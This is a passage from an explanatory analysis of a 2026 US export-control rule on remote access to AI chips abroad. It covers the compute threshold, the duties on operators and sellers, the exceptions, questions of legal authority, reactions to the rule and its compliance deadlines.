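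This gives sellers more information than they had when they knew only the next buyer in the chain, but that information still comes from the operator. A shell company with a false owner could still deceive the operator, and through it the seller. The government receives the records only if it asks for them, so officials can use the rule to investigate a suspicious data centre but do not get a running list of who rents chips.

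BIS will decide licence applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply. The agency can also tell a company directly that a particular shipment needs a licence, whatever the company knew beforehand. This lets officials act on intelligence about a data centre that they do not want to publish.

### How much compute is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the limit of 12,000,000 equals about 758 H100s. Fewer of the newer chips would exceed it. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s, 223 B300s, or four 72-chip racks of Nvidia's GB300 system would be enough.

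At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s running for 90 days would perform:

758 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

That is roughly a quarter of the EU's 10^25 threshold and about 2% of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. A Chinese developer that stayed at the limit would need about 13 months to reach the EU threshold and more than ten years to reach California's. The limit still allows useful work. Training AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^23 operations, which 758 H100s could perform in about four days.

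The limit is lower than the thresholds in earlier US policy. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive more than twice as much without a licence, 26.9 million TPP a year. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres using more than 10 megawatts. 758 H100s draw only about 1 megawatt, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips.

A threshold this low makes sense if the aim is to deny China computing power in general, since companies can use 758 chips to adapt models or serve customers as well as to train. It would work poorly for overseeing dangerous training runs, because operators would have to investigate many customers who could not train a frontier model.

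The limit also applies to each data centre or linked group, not to each Chinese company's total. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, 7,000 in all, without putting any provider over the limit. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model on all of them, but the company could still run ten smaller jobs or serve users from every site. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether an operator must add up the chips it provides to different restricted companies. If an operator provided 300 H100s to each of three Chinese startups, it would exceed the limit only if those chips were counted together.

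### How the duty moves from the seller to the operator

A few months after the Japanese operator receives its 2,000 chips, one of its Chinese customers asks to use 300 more H100s. The operator would then be providing 800 to restricted companies, or about 12.7 million TPP. It needs a licence before it agrees, even though the chips stay in the same racks and keep the same owner.

This works because US export rules cover transfers within a foreign country as well as shipments across borders, and BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer. The duty falls on whoever has the chips at the time, even if that operator never signed anything with the exporter and the chips have passed through several owners.

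An exporter that ships without a licence must notify the buyer that any later change to the restricted use needs BIS's authorisation and that the buyer must follow the agency's know-your-customer guidance. If each later seller does the same, the notice should reach the final operator, though a smuggler is unlikely to pass it on.

The rule uses chip exports to regulate both chip sellers and cloud providers. Before a sale, the seller must check how the cloud provider screens its customers. Once the chips are installed, the provider must monitor how much computing power it gives restricted companies. If it does this badly, the next seller must treat the provider's records as a warning sign, which threatens the provider's supply of new chips. Sellers could already impose such conditions by contract, as Nvidia did with its 50% limit on Chinese business, but a federal licence requirement now backs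 them.

BIS may find it difficult to enforce the operator's duty directly. It has no general right to inspect billing records at a data centre in Osaka, and the operator may have no staff or property in the United States. Threatening to refuse the operator new chips is more practical, at least if the operator plans to expand.

### Five countries where most buyers need a licence

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Unlike section 744.24, this requirement applies regardless of what the chips are for. A Malaysian hospital group that wants them for medical research needs a licence just as a cloud company does.

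When BIS reviews an application, it will consider US national security, how good the country's export controls are, and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. BIS can add more countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, so Microsoft can supply its data centres in Malaysia without a country licence. In return, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report includes the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports resemble a central registry of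 chip owners, but they cover only American buyers in the five countries, who are probably the ones BIS least needs to worry about. They also lack the serial numbers an inspector would need to match a particular chip to a sale.

The exemption covers only the country licence. To rent Tencent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, Microsoft would need a licence under section 744.24, like any other operator. The exemption still gives American cloud companies an advantage in South-East Asia, because they can receive chips without waiting for BIS, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for each purchase.

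### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does not apply when a data centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter files a report with BIS. The rule defines such a system as a tool used only to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. Online shops use these tools to suggest products, and social media companies use them to choose what appears in a user's feed. A system that generates new content does not qualify.

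The exception could be valuable to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which need recommender systems for their main businesses. A ByteDance subsidiary could rent 10,000 H100s in Japan to choose videos for TikTok users, but it would need a licence to rent 1,000 to train a chatbot.

The difference is easy to write into a contract but hard for an operator to check. Recommender systems are also AI models that need training, and the software that Rahman and Tajdari tested could distinguish training from other work, but not a recommender from a language model. The operator could examine the customer's code, which cloud companies usually promise not to do, or rely on the customer's word. BIS would have a report from the exporter, who would know even less than the operator.

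### The January 2026 policy had already asked about remote users

Ten months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used chip export licences to control remote access inside China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to buyers in China and Macau. BIS would instead decide each case separately if the applicant met several conditions. For example, total shipments could not exceed half of what American customers had received, and an independent American laboratory had to test a sample of the chips.

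The conditions also covered remote use of the chips. The Chinese buyer had to have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out prohibited users, such as organisations barred for military reasons. Its facility had to limit cloud services, including training and inference, to prevent unauthorised access. The applicant had to give BIS a list of remote users that were in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or had parent companies there, which for a Chinese cloud company would be nearly all its customers.

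| | January 2026 policy | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | China and Macau | Any data centre outside the United States |
| Chips | H200 and weaker equivalents | All advanced AI chips under export control |
| Who screens users | The buyer in China | The foreign operator, with the seller collecting evidence |
| Minimum amount of compute | None | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
| What the government receives | A list of remote users with the application | The seller's records, if it asks |

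The January policy would give officials more information, because they would have the names before deciding whether to allow the sale. But it depends on a Chinese company refusing customers on behalf of the US government. If one of those customers were a Chinese military laboratory, the Chinese government might order the company to provide the service, and an American inspector would have little chance of finding out. The policy was also untested as of May, because none of the approved chips had shipped.

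The November rule relies on operators in Japan, Malaysia or Norway, who have less reason to protect a Chinese customer and more reason to fear losing their supply of American chips. This makes its checks more believable, though the rule collects less information.

The January policy also created an odd difference between locations. BIS would consider a Chinese company's application to buy H200s for use in China, but would still presume refusal if the same company wanted them for its own data centre abroad. Renting above the limit from somebody else's data centre now falls between the two, because BIS will consider it case by case but the operator has to apply.

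### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The main legal objection to the rule is based on BIS's statements in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power is not an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls did not stop data centres from providing remote access before November 2026. It thinks the new rule significantly narrows the 2009 position but does not abandon it.

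WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, the unfinished bill that would let it control remote access directly. Congress described the bill as expanding the agency's powers. A critic can ask why BIS wanted the law if it already had the power.

This question is reasonable but not decisive. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have, because a clear statute is harder to challenge. BIS can also argue that it is regulating the chip rather than the rental. Export law has long let BIS consider how a buyer will use a product, and BIS now treats providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies as a use of a chip that can require a licence. On this view, the 2009 opinion is still correct that a rental exports nothing to the customer, but the chip itself is an exported good and remains under US export controls.

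That argument is strongest for new sales. When Nvidia ships chips to Japan, nobody disputes that it is exporting something, and a licence that depends on the chips' future use resembles other export controls. The argument is weaker when an operator adds a Chinese customer two years later. BIS has to describe the new contract as a transfer of the chip, although the operator would say it has only sold a service.

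The rule's legal basis is weakest for existing rentals. Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. But a data centre that has rented chips to Tencent since 2025 and continues unchanged has neither exported anything nor changed how it uses the chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. That may be why the stated consequence of not having one is to "face future export restrictions", which BIS can impose by restricting chip sales without proving that the existing rental was illegal.

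#### Were some earlier rentals already illegal?

BIS also says that some rentals needed a licence well before November 2026. Since October 2023, a rule has required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Most companies understood this to mean a Chinese buyer or owner. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS writes that the requirement "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments whose official recipient or end user was such a company. It also covers a shipment if a Chinese company was the indirect purchaser, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

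The two tests would catch different rentals:

- An operator with 40,000 H100s that rents 16,000 to one Chinese developer passes the older test, because the developer has only 40% of the computing power. But it is providing about 253 million TPP, 21 times the new limit.
- An operator with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to one Chinese developer is below the new limit, at about 9.5 million TPP. But the developer has 60% of the chips, so on BIS's reading the exporter needed a licence if it knew about the arrangement.

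The older test could therefore affect deals that companies and journalists had treated as lawful. For example, if Tencent's 15,000 B200s made up more than half of its Japanese provider's data centre, BIS might argue that whoever exported the chips should have applied for a licence. Public reports of the deal do not settle this.

*BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules the idea that the prohibition had existed since 2023 without the industry noticing. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, and the 50% figure comes from BIS's explanation three years later. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deals "contestable".

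BIS has a better case against a data centre built and equipped for a single Chinese tenant, because one can naturally say the chips were "for" the tenant, whoever owned them on paper. Its case is much weaker against an ordinary cloud company whose Chinese customer happened to grow from 45% to 55% of its business. A company that BIS tried to punish could cite the 2009 and 2014 statements and argue that it had no fair warning.

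Challenging the whole rule in advance would be harder. The export control statute lets BIS issue binding rules without first proposing them and taking comments, and it exempts BIS from most of the ordinary court review of agency decisions. A court may therefore first consider these questions when a company contests a penalty.

### Supporters, industry and foreign governments

Supporters mainly argue that banning the sale of a chip to a company makes no sense if the company can use the same chip over the internet. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the remote access bill, had told Congress that cloud access gave China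 "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to the Associated Press.

The argument about the inconsistency is persuasive, but the rule's effect depends on how Chinese companies respond. Some will use domestic chips or rent smaller amounts from more providers. Others may return to smugglers and pay their higher prices.

The industry's complaints are mostly about whether anyone can comply. Law firms advising cloud companies point to the low limit, the vague definition of linked data centres, and customer contracts that do not let providers ask the necessary questions. Morrison Foerster considers the limit and the method of adding up computing power the main issues for companies to raise with BIS. These firms have some reason to emphasise the difficulties because they earn money advising worried clients, but they are describing real gaps in the text, since an operator cannot calculate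 whether it is over the limit without knowing whose chips to add together.

China objects to the rule as a whole. A foreign ministry spokesman called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its laws to other countries' trade, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures days before President Xi was due to meet President Trump in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China could again restrict rare earth exports, since the truce covering them expires on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*.

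Even someone who gives no weight to China's interests could object to the rule on grounds of jurisdiction. If a Japanese company rents computers in Japan to a Chinese customer, and both governments allow it, the Japanese government might reasonably ask why the United States should decide whether the rental can go ahead. The American answer is that the company accepted this condition when it bought American chips. That argument is more convincing for chips bought in December 2026 than for chips bought in 2024, when BIS's published position was that the service needed no licence.

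Governments in the five countries have reasons to cooperate even if they reject this argument. Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by adding organisations to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister had announced the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use. If Malaysia publishes or shares those figures, they will provide a check on operators' reports that does not depend on the operators' customers.

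The Trump administration still supports selling some chips to China. On 16 November, the day the rule came out, the president called the sale of chips below the most advanced level "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get permission to buy an older chip than to rent a newer one.

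### Data centres in the United States

The rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres in the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia could try to rent them in the United States instead, where providers have had no comparable duty to find out who owns their customers. The Commerce Department's 2024 know-your-customer proposal would have helped close this gap.

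The US government may prefer Chinese customers to use American data centres, where it can obtain records and order providers to cut off a customer. But the rule does not require providers to keep those records or report their customers, so this advantage depends on officials already knowing which providers or customers to investigate.

The rule also does not supervise American developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI are not restricted companies, so it does not limit the 6.13 million H100-equivalents they had at the end of 2025. OpenAI could do a training run of 10^27 operations in Texas or Norway, and the rule would not require anyone to report its size. An operator in Norway would have to check who owned OpenAI, but not what it was training.

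### The deadline in February 2027

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies on a large scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. Whether an operator meets the deadline therefore depends partly on how fast BIS works, and because BIS reviews each application individually, it could easily take longer than the time available.

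The provision does not define the "significant" volume of computing power that requires a licence. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12,000,000 TPP limit. If so, Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan, at 36,000 TPP each, total 45 times the limit. The provider could cut the contract to 333 chips to stay below the limit, obtain a licence for the rest, or continue without one and risk losing access to new American chips. Providers in South-East Asia that have signed long contracts with Chinese customers face the same choice.

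BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, only 29 days before the deadline, and the comment period does not delay any of the duties. The agency could use those 29 days to clarify whose chips an operator must add together. Otherwise, operators will have to interpret the rule themselves, and the cautious ones will probably choose the reading that leaves them with the fewest Chinese customers.
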